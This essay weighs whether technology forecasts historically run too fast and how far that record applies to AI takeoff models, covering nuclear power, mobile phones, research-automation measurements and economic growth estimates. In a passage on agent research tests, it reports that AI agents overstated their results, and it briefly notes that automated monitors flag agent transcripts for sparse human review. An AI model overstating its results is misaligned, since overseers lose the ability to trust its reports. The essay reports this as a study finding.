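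All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

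The size of the surprise depends on the uncertain parts of METR's estimate. If the acceleration were 1.4-fold, as found across all developers, and AI's share were still 80%, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.3. That would be close to the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, who Mowshowitz notes had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. If the acceleration were 1.9-fold and AI's share were half, the factor would be 1.45.

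The forecast had done badly, so it was right to revise it. But a forecast that follows the latest data can overshoot if those data reflect a temporary burst, as the Atomic Energy Commission's forecasts did during the boom in reactor orders. One year of faster progress, measured mostly at one company, is not enough to rule out a temporary burst.

### Capability and use

Forecasts of AI use are harder to summarize than forecasts of AI capability. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and the use of AI at work, although AI still helps with only a small share of working hours. They overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Most correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

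The boldest public predictions about the use of AI have mostly been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by August. It counted only one as correct, a forecast about capability, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Of the four it counted as missed, three were about use: Hinton's on radiologists, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one about programming by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so these five are weak evidence about ordinary forecasters.

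Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. If Anthropic first reached 90% in that month, the timing ratio is between 3 and 6. But Amodei had said in October 2025 that his prediction had already come true inside the company, which would make the ratio 1.2 to 2.3. Both calculations are generous to him because he had not limited his forecast to Anthropic, whose programmers have early access to its models and strong reasons to use them.

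Writing most of the code is also different from doing most of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–24. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated from this that each researcher's output had at least doubled, assuming the code was as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

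## Do forecasts run too fast as a rule?

Forecasts of AI ran too fast for decades but have mostly run too slow since about 2024, so a writer could use AI to argue either way. Several researchers have tried to find out how forecasts usually err by grading large collections of old ones.

### What the graded collections found

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as correct if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

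About 45% of the forecasts passed. The rate was about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field. Cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Albright argues that forecasters did better in computing and communications because both were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

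This kind of grading can catch forecasts that were too fast, but not ones that were too slow. An innovation due by 2000 counted as correct whether it arrived in 1970 or 1999, so the 80% does not show that Kahn and Wiener judged the pace of computing well. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argued that anyone who extended the trends of 1966, as the Hudson Institute did, would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, drugs and daily life, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

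In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They put 25 other innovations on a "less likely" list and called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or a chance of between 17% and 83%. Each item on the main list should therefore have had a chance above 83%, but fewer than half of them arrived.

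*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event about as often as they underestimated it. The project behind the paper began with 310 verified forecasts and later expanded to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast time, so an event due in 10 years had to happen 7 to 13 years after the forecast. About 38% of forecasts up to 10 years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

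The even split is the best direct evidence against the view that forecasts run too fast as a rule. But it probably undercounts forecasts that were too fast, because events that still have not happened have no final timing error to include.

Long-range forecasts did much better in Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The two US Army researchers collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to grade them. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technologies averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65.

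Most of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from the grading rules. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if, by 2020, any country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental deployment. If a technology forecast in 1996 for 2020 arrived in 2005, they would give the forecast full credit, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, with a timing ratio of 0.375.

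The futurists graded by the programmer Dan Luu did far worse. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people by their results, and graded their predictions as written. Most had made too few clear predictions that had come due. Of the three he could score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil often expected change too soon. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the annual gain at that time at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

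The results of an older study fall between these extremes. In 1976 the historian George Wise examined more than 1,500 predictions that Americans had published between 1890 and 1940 and judged that fewer than half had come true or were in progress.

### Trends without a forecaster

Forecasts made by a formula aren't influenced by hope for a result or a desire for attention, as human forecasts may be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a very simple formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They took the average rate at which a technology's cost had changed over the five years before a past date and extended it forward. Repeating this for every possible starting date gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

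Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Over longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the formula predicted, although there was less data. Simply extending a trend therefore produces forecasts that are, at most, slightly too fast.

The errors still became large. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes used and *τ* the number of years ahead, the average squared error (in the logarithm of cost) grows roughly in proportion to

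*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The *τ* comes from random shocks that accumulate each year, and the *τ*²/*m* from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the expression equals 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. Long-range forecasts will therefore often be badly wrong even if they are unbiased, and a low success rate is not by itself a sign of excessive optimism.

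### Why the scores are weak evidence

Muehlhauser later looked for better studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, his review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concludes that it is hard to learn much from these studies.

One problem is that vague wording makes forecasts hard to score. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Forecasters were more precise in 1967, when they expected installed power in the European Economic Community to grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. They must have meant nuclear power, because the starting figure is so low. The six countries that belonged to the community in 1967 had roughly 90,000 megawatts of nuclear power in 2000, so the forecast was about four times the actual figure (a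 level ratio of about 4).

Forecasters also seldom stated probabilities, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Being right half the time is excellent if they gave each forecast a 50% chance, but terrible if they gave each 95%. Most studies didn't compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so nobody knows how hard the questions were. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts.

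Grading rules can even change the direction of an error. In a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues, commissioned by Muehlhauser, researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, a level ratio of 0.94, which most people would call a good forecast. But employment had already reached 55% in 1985, after 7 years instead of 12, so the researchers marked the forecast as wrong. Another forecast, from 1975, described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the researchers recorded an error of 13 years, although the forecaster may only have meant that the equipment would stay the same. Both count as slow errors, and enough of these could make a collection of forecasts look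 balanced when it actually ran too fast.

Graders also have a lot of discretion. An article that Luu criticizes credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, based on 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones out of 147. Luu checked the list the article cited and got 7%. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9, but said the score would be 7 or 8 if he gave credit for getting the direction right. Kott and Perconti could report 76%, 81% or 89% for the same 81 forecasts, depending on whether they averaged the scores, counted the forecasts that were at least half right, or counted the forecasts that pointed to promising research.

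People tend to grade their own forecasts generously. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate. Even independent graders with the same instructions disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model regrade some of Isaac Asimov's predictions on the three-point scale that human graders had used. The model gave the same score as the human graders on 7 of the 10 predictions it could match.

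### Which forecasts survive to be graded

Researchers can grade only the forecasts they find, and which ones they find depends partly on how the forecasts turned out. This selection bias can make forecasts seem to run too fast as a rule even when they don't. Suppose 100 published forecasts prove too fast and 100 prove too slow. Failed promises make better stories, so later writers remember 30 of the fast forecasts and 10 of the slow ones. Anyone who counts only the remembered forecasts will find that 75% were too fast, although the true share was half.

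Selection can also hide a real bias. Suppose that of 100 forecasts, 40 concern machines that their developers abandoned, and all 40 were too fast. The other 60 concern technologies that people now use, and half of those forecasts were too fast and half too slow. In total, 70 of the 100 were too fast. But a historian who starts from technologies now in use and looks up what people once expected of them will find an even split. The historian wouldn't think to look for forecasts about the abandoned machines, and the companies that made those machines may have left no records.

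Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, because they wanted to study technologies that improve. They identified those 13 from the complete record, which no forecaster had at the time. Their result therefore applies to someone who already knows that a technology will keep getting cheaper. They mention that experts spent several decades forecasting US nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three.

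Some errors on the slow side can't be graded because nobody predicted the invention at all. Kott and Perconti consider these omissions just as serious as false predictions, but did not try to count them. In the comments on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, one reader gives home computers, the web and antibiotics as examples. Another replies that Murray Leinster described networked home computers in a 1946 short story. Omissions are hard to count because writers have published so much speculation that a searcher can find a match for almost anything.

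A mean can mislead even when the sample is complete. An event forecast for ten years from now can come at most ten years early, but it can come any number of years late. If one event takes half the forecast time and another takes twice the forecast time, the errors are equal in proportion, but the mean ratio of actual to forecast time is 1.25. Using the median avoids most of this problem.

### The cases side by side

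Well-known cases such as nuclear power and mobile phones are subject to the same selection effect, so the number of forecasts among them that were too fast or too slow is weak evidence about forecasts in general. These cases are more useful for comparing what went wrong, as in the table.

| Technology | What was forecast | Error | Main friction, or what the forecast missed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
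| Nuclear power | US capacity in 1980 (1967) | Fast, level 2.9 | Weaker demand, canceled orders | Trend in orders |
| Nuclear power | Construction cost of US reactors | Fast, cost 2.1–3.8 | Regulation, extra labor, rework | Engineering estimate |
| Factory motors | Gain implied by fuel savings | Slow, level about 0.08 | Redesigned factories | Engineering estimate (reconstructed) |
| Computers | Falling use of office paper by 1980 | Fast, timing 5 | Office habits | Consultant's judgment |
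| Computers | Productivity growth after 2004 | Fast, level 2.3 | End of a boom | Measured trend |
| Space Shuttle | Flights by 1990 | Fast, level about 14 | Few payloads, slow servicing | Engineering and economic estimate for its promoter |
| Fusion | Demonstration reactor by 1998, if funded | Fast, timing at least 2.3 if the condition is ignored | Funding, unsolved physics | Engineering estimate |
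| Megaprojects | Cost at approval | Median near 1, mean cost about 1.5 | Missed work, rare disasters | Planners and promoters |
| Self-driving cars | Nine optimistic forecasts | Fast, median timing at least 2.0 | Reliability | Mostly promoters |
| Mobile phones | US subscribers in 2000 | Slow, level under 0.01 | Falling prices, personal use | Market estimate |
| Internet | Traffic in 2000, if it doubled every 100 days | Fast, level 1,100–1,900 | End of a two-year burst | Trend repeated by promoters |
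| Solar power | Cost in 2020 | Slow, cost about 0.26 | Limits that did not exist | Models with built-in limits |
| AI | Computer chess champion by 1967 | Fast, timing 4 | Difficulty of the problem | Expert's judgment |
| AI | FrontierMath score for end of 2026 | Slow, level at most 0.34 | Faster progress from reasoning models | Measured trend |

The basis of a forecast does not reliably determine whether it will be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Promoters have a reason to promise too much, and most did. But the companies that sold electric motors promised savings on coal and delivered larger savings elsewhere, and Chicago's first cellular operator got about half its expected first-year orders within a week. Engineers were too optimistic about reactors, but a calculation based on the efficiency of electric motors would have greatly underestimated their benefit to factories. Forecasts that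 extended past trends also missed in both directions.

### What separates fast errors from slow ones

The size of the project is an obvious possible explanation. Reactors, railways and the Shuttle were large undertakings that had to work as a whole, whereas phones and solar panels are small units that factories make by the million. Size explains differences in construction cost fairly well, but it cannot explain why self-driving cars, which are also mass-produced, arrived so late. Iridium's 66 satellites were repeated units too, but the company lacked customers. Repeating a unit makes its construction cost easier to predict, but not when it will work well enough or whether people will want it.

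The serious consequences of failure slowed reactors and self-driving cars, and they make hospitals cautious about AI. They make forecasts too early mainly when people rely on demonstrations, which reveal little about rare failures. Losing an office memo has minor consequences, but the decline of office paper still began far later than forecast, because other sources of delay remained.

Technologies may spread faster when each user can decide alone, but the examples are mixed. People could try ChatGPT in a minute, while factory owners had to rebuild before they got the full benefit of electric motors. But travelers were free to buy an Iridium phone, and almost none did. And the software company that set out to double its developers' output within twelve months did so in ten, even though it had to change how hundreds of people worked. Its managers wanted the change and had set the target themselves,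 which may matter more than how many people had to agree.

Accuracy depends more clearly on what is being forecast. Fye and colleagues found that experts did best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when. *Futurism's Track Record* reports a similar impression from old predictions, that futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible, often too early with their dates, and poor at guessing which feasible products people would buy. Kay mentioned automated department stores, which were technically possible by 1998 but which nobody seemed to want. Luu notes that Dixon roughly foresaw how cheap phone lines would become but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

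Forecasts of use don't always run too fast, and forecasts of capability can also be wrong. Forecasters greatly underestimated the use of mobile phones, while self-driving technology itself arrived later than forecast. Forecasts of economic output were too low for factory motors and too high for computers after 2004. Moving from capability to cost, use and output adds more ways to be wrong, but the errors don't always go in the same direction.

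The graded collections agree most strongly that forecasts about computers or information technology were more accurate than others. Albright's judges, the Army scientists and Fye and colleagues all found this. In the military forecasts, 36 of the 38 about information were at least half right, compared with 30 of the 43 about physical equipment, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But a simple trend predicted the cost of solar panels well, though they are physical objects, and the paperless office took far longer than expected, despite being an information technology.

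Albright's explanation fits these exceptions better than the division does. Forecasters could extend long records of falling costs in computing and solar power, but they had no such record for the habits of office workers. By the formula above, a ten-year forecast based on 30 years of data has a typical error about a third smaller than one based on five years. The worst trend forecasts relied on short bursts, such as two years of exceptional internet growth or a few years of reactor orders. A forecast that extends the fastest period in a series will usually run too fast, because that period was unusual.

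A long record does not prevent forecasting errors when the pace changes permanently. Todd's forecast of AI scores gave too much weight to the older, slower trend, although someone forecasting the internet in 1996 would have been right to rely on the older, slower trend there.

### The rule that survives

The evidence does not support a rule that technology forecasts run too fast. Publicized promises often do, but the one large study that graded timing in both directions found an even split between forecasts that were too fast and too slow, and forecasts from simple trends showed no significant bias for the first 11 years. A standard correction, such as doubling every predicted wait, would have helped with American reactors and self-driving cars but made forecasts of mobile phones and recent AI even worse.

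A narrower rule does hold for dates. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to work in *F* years and treats that as the date when people will widely use it. The technology actually works after *A* years, and wide use takes *D* years more. The timing ratio for wide use is then

(*A* + *D*) / *F*.

If the forecast of the technology was exactly right, *A* equals *F* and the ratio is 1 + *D*/*F*, which is always above 1. With *F* at 10 years and *D* at 5, it is 1.5. The forecast of wide use avoids a fast error only if the technology arrives at least *D* years earlier than forecast, which in this example means within five years instead of ten. Leaving out friction always moves the forecast date earlier, but a large enough slow error about the technology can cancel the effect.

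No similar rule holds for the size of a technology's effect. A forecaster who ignores friction often also ignores falling prices, new kinds of customers and better ways of organizing work. These can make the eventual effect much larger than expected, as happened with factory motors.

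## How far the record applies to AI takeoff models

The rule about dates for wide use has limited bearing on takeoff models, which are mostly about how fast AI companies could build more capable AI. The past cases are therefore better evidence about any dates the models give for wide use than about their forecasts of AI capabilities.

### What three takeoff models calculate

Tom Davidson built the model that many later ones start from, for a 2023 report to Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. He measured progress by "effective compute", which is the computing power behind the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms:

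effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson guessed that the second kind of AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. If humans did all the research, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take 8 years. Adding more bottlenecks raised this to 12 years, and letting AI do a growing share of the work cut it to 5. When he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median was about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

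The word "readily" excludes much of the friction of adopting AI, because a task counts as soon as an organization could profitably hand it to AI within a year if it made this a priority, whether or not any organization does. Davidson listed among his model's limitations that it "ignores lags between developing and deploying AIs". When he adjusted the results by hand for what the model left out, he kept the median at 3 years but widened the range to 0.3–20 years.

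Epoch AI's *GATE* follows the effects further into the economy. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks and so raises output, and some of that output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses all the investment to maximize consumption over time. Expanding quickly costs extra, and the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. But the model leaves out regulations that keep AI out of jobs such as judging, and it does not distinguish mental from manual work. Its designers acknowledge that they had "very limited empirical evidence" for many of its most important numbers.

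Using a planner could bias the result in either direction, because a planner avoids waste but has no competitors pushing it to move faster. Ryan Greenblatt, in a review that Epoch AI published, thought the takeoff in GATE was much too slow. He called some of its assumptions "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", and even its very fast scenarios were slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it.

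The latest full version of the AI Futures Model dates from August 2026. It gives dates for milestones such as the automated coder. Lifland and colleagues explain its main method with a simpler calculation. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. The time until they are *U* times as fast is then

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for *u*, 5 months for *d* and 20 for *U*, the speed he associates with an automated coder. With these values, the formula gives about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, the formula gives May 2029.

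The full model also includes the computing power that experiments need. Since August it has included the time it takes to train a new AI before better algorithms become useful, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of its builders, still warned that "in real life AI R&D has many more steps and interacting stages". He therefore set a minimum length of six months for a quarter of his simulated takeoffs. He also capped the length of many others, because the model doesn't include the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips.

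The main omissions of the three models push in both directions.

| Model | Omissions that make it too fast | Omissions that make it too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Delays in deployment, shortage of data | Sudden breakthroughs |
| GATE | Regulation, shortage of data, manual work | Superhuman ability, inventions outside AI |
| AI Futures Model | Shortage of data, unmodeled steps in research | Automated chip design and production |

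### The argument from past forecasts

The case for discounting takeoff models has three premises.

1. Forecasts that leave out friction run too fast.
2. Takeoff models leave out friction.
3. Takeoff models resemble those earlier forecasts in the respects that made them run too fast.

If all three are true, takeoff will probably be slower than the models predict.

Many frictionless forecasts have been too slow, including forecasts of AI, which counts against the claim that such forecasts run too fast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, whose framework Davidson extended. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. After five years at those rates, the forecast would be less than a 200th of the actual figure. A 10,000-fold increase takes about 7.2 years at the forecast rate and 3.9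 years at the actual rate.

Most of the error was in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the forecast 1.3 times. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and assumed slower progress than it found, partly because she expected general AI to be harder to improve than a program for one narrow task. Like the floor costs in models of solar power, this allowance for difficulty made the forecast worse. In 2025 John Crox put newer growth rates into Davidson's model, along with a higher estimate of how much research AI could already do. The model's date for full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030.

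A defender of the argument can correctly reply that Cotra and Davidson misjudged the technology, and that people will still take time to adopt it once it exists. But the argument then applies only to forecasts of use, and gives no reason to change the forecast of when a company will first build a very capable system.

The claim that takeoff models leave out friction is also only partly true. The models include scarce chips, diminishing returns to research and, in the AI Futures Model, training time. They mostly leave out institutions, such as courts, regulators, managers and customers. Institutions caused much of the delay in earlier technologies, so the claim is true of the friction that matters most for wide use, though much less true of the friction inside a laboratory.

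The weakest premise in the argument for applying this record to AI takeoff models is that they resemble earlier forecasts. Unlike a nuclear reactor, AI can help build its successor, and it is already writing the code. An AI company can also use its own system without any customer's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI still has to learn from the world outside the company, so the company cannot get far by itself. The strength of that reply depends on the kind of work involved.

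### Research inside the laboratory

AI companies can use their own systems in research without waiting for others to adopt them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. By comparison, factory owners took about 20 years to increase electric motors' share of their machine power from 5% to 53%.

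These figures come from Claude's own judgment. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how its staff did them, and had a separate copy of Claude rate the degree of automation. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

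Claude leads 26% of the work, but that share isn't fully automated, because people still spend time supervising it. If it took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the staff would get through their work 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower because of the supervision, or higher because Claude also helps with the rest.

Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. As with every forecast from early growth, the early figures don't show where growth will level off. An S-curve that starts at 1% in February, reaches 26% in August and levels off at 100% would pass 95% around March 2027, but a curve that levels off at 50% would fit the same two figures equally well.

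AI agents have done less well in tests of whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human method, which lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They spent thousands of dollars on computing, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's gain. They also overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

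*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes two similar trials in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

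One training method and two papers are a very small sample, and most human researchers would also have done badly on these tests. Still, the results suggest why progress could be fast in engineering and slower in deciding what to try. Companies can automatically check whether code runs, but judging whether an idea was worth spending six days on takes experienced people.

Employees of AI companies disagree widely about how much AI helps them. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speedups reached 12-fold in October 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that such numbers are implausible. He calculates that a company whose researchers were 7 times as fast would rather lose 98% of them than give up its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the newest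 AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli takes this to mean a speedup of about 1.3-fold.

The OpenAI question is better because it makes people think about what they would give up. But GPT-5.2 was already useful to programmers, so 1.3 measures the gain over an older AI and understates the gain over having no AI. The true speedup is probably in the wide range between the two figures.

However good AI gets at research, it will still have to run experiments, which need chips and time. Tadepalli cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the computing power for experiments makes progress 1.24 times as fast if AI's help stays the same. A faster researcher with the same chips spends more of the day waiting. Similar waits delayed construction workers at reactor sites, but takeoff models already include this constraint, so it is no reason to discount them further.

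Checking agents' work could also slow research, though it does not seem to slow it much at Anthropic yet. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. If the company or a regulator required people to review a large share, checking would seriously delay research.

Opinions about the date still differ after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half, lower than the AI Futures Project does, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development. These forecasts differ by about a year, which is small compared with the delays in earlier technologies.

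### Chips, power and data centers

Building computing capacity is in many ways ordinary construction, so the record of megaprojects should apply to it. Some of the projects below were early and others late, based on their owners' announcements.

| Project | Plan | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC chip factory, Arizona | Announced in 2020, production in 2024 | Production in late 2024 | Timing about 1.1 |
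| Intel chip factory, Ohio | Announced in January 2022, production in 2025 | Not open; Intel moved the date to 2030 or 2031 | Timing at least 1.2 |
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | In May 2024, 100,000 chips by fall 2025 | Running in September 2024 | Timing about 0.2 |
| xAI's Colossus 2, Memphis | In January 2026, 1.5 gigawatts by April | 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September | Level about 1.6 |

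The last ratio would be lower if Elon Musk, who announced the plan, was counting power for cooling. The first Colossus opened more than a year early because xAI put it in an empty factory and used mostly standard equipment. Data centers are more like solar farms than reactors because they consist of rows of nearly identical machines, and an owner can start using the first rows before the last ones arrive. Four well-known projects can't establish a typical ratio, but computing power also grew mostly on schedule in the grading of *AI 2027*.

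Electricity is a more serious obstacle. *Queued Up* (2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that only 14% of the power plant capacity that developers asked to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. Many of the proposals were speculative, so the failure rate for serious projects may be lower than 86%. But plants that opened in 2023 had typically waited nearly five years after asking to connect, far longer than it takes to build a data center.

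A forecaster who added those five years to every data center's schedule would have been wrong about Colossus, because xAI brought in gas turbines to generate power on the site. The writer Gwern Branwen described this kind of mistake in *Technology Forecasting* (2014). He argued that pessimists tend to picture one way of reaching a goal, find an obstacle to it, and conclude that nobody will reach the goal, even though only one way has to work.

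Pursuing several options at once can greatly shorten a delay. Suppose a company could get power from the grid, from gas turbines or from an old power station, and each might take anywhere from 2 to 10 years, with all times equally likely. Any one of them takes 6 years on average. If the times are independent and the company pursues all three, the fastest takes 4 years on average.

Gwern's point is weaker when every route has the same obstacle. Gas turbines now have waiting lists too, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. A reactor developer in 1975 could not avoid the licensing authority, and a list of obstacles would have predicted the delays quite well. His point also depends on the company being able to afford several routes at once.

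Money may become the common obstacle. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, and its growth at fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring one company's spending to $640 billion a year, about 2% of the US economy. Investors could pay for some of that in advance, but eventually customers would have to. Slow adoption would then slow research too, even if the research itself needed no customers.

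### The wider economy

The economic effects of AI so far have come more from building it than from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US economic output by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes to imported equipment, which adds nothing to domestic output. Including the extra spending by people whose shares had risen, he put the total at about 0.6%. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

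That is a poor match for a forecast of rapid economic change in 2026, but none of the three models made one. In Davidson's model, takeoff begins when AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, roughly a tenth of world output at the time.

Economists who expect slow growth from AI often rely on the idea of weak links. If a product needs many steps, the slowest ones limit how much anyone can make, however cheap the others become. Davidson's model contains the same idea. Suppose AI does a share *x* of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and workers move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of substitution *σ* below 1 between tasks, output rises by a factor of

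(1 − *x*)^(−1 / (1 − *σ*)).

Davidson's best guess amounts to an elasticity of about 0.67. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's code and human effort in software. That is a narrower quantity, but it shows how much the choice of elasticity matters.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if *σ* is 0.67 | Output if *σ* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
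| 50% | 8 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 22 times |

Weak links greatly reduce the gain, but even the lower figures would be extraordinary if they were reached within a few years. The formula doesn't specify when the gains would arrive. It also assumes that every worker can move to a task that AI cannot do, and that the economy has enough buildings and machines for them. Davidson guessed that with unlimited AI but no additional equipment, output would rise only about sixfold, even if AI did every cognitive task.

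Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate how quickly automation could accelerate growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They measured how automation had contributed to past US growth and built a model in which it keeps spreading through the production of goods and ideas. Growth in the model accelerates slowly. Output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

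Their calculation formalizes the argument from past cases and has the same weakness. If AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, a model fitted to those machines will underestimate the pace. The calculation is strongest for work that people have to do in person or that the law reserves for them.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects a similar result for more practical reasons. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to US growth. Government, health care, education and nonprofits make up a large part of the economy and change slowly. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, companies would still have to wait for trials and approval. Cowen still considers AI important, since an extra half a point a year would make the economy about 10% larger after 20 years than it would otherwise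 be, and 22% larger after 40. His forecast doesn't depend on AI research being slow, because rapid progress in the laboratory would only tighten the other constraints.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research will advance far ahead of use. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay, distinguishes inventing new methods, developing products, early use and wide adoption. They expect all four stages together to take decades, as they did for electricity, because organizations and laws change at human speed and people will want evidence that a system is safe before using it in dangerous settings. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs.

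The AI Futures Project could accept much of the evidence about slow adoption in hospitals and courts and still predict superintelligence soon, because the takeoff it describes happens inside one company. Regulators and managers would then be dealing with a far more capable system than the one they had been slow to adopt.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after AI surpasses people at AI research. The AI Futures Model treats AI that can do all white-collar work as a further research milestone. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress dispute this step, because AI may need data from other kinds of work, and that METR's report has no evidence on it. A company can generate as many programming problems as it needs and check the answers automatically, but it can't do this for negotiating a merger or running a school, where results take months and depend on other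 people.

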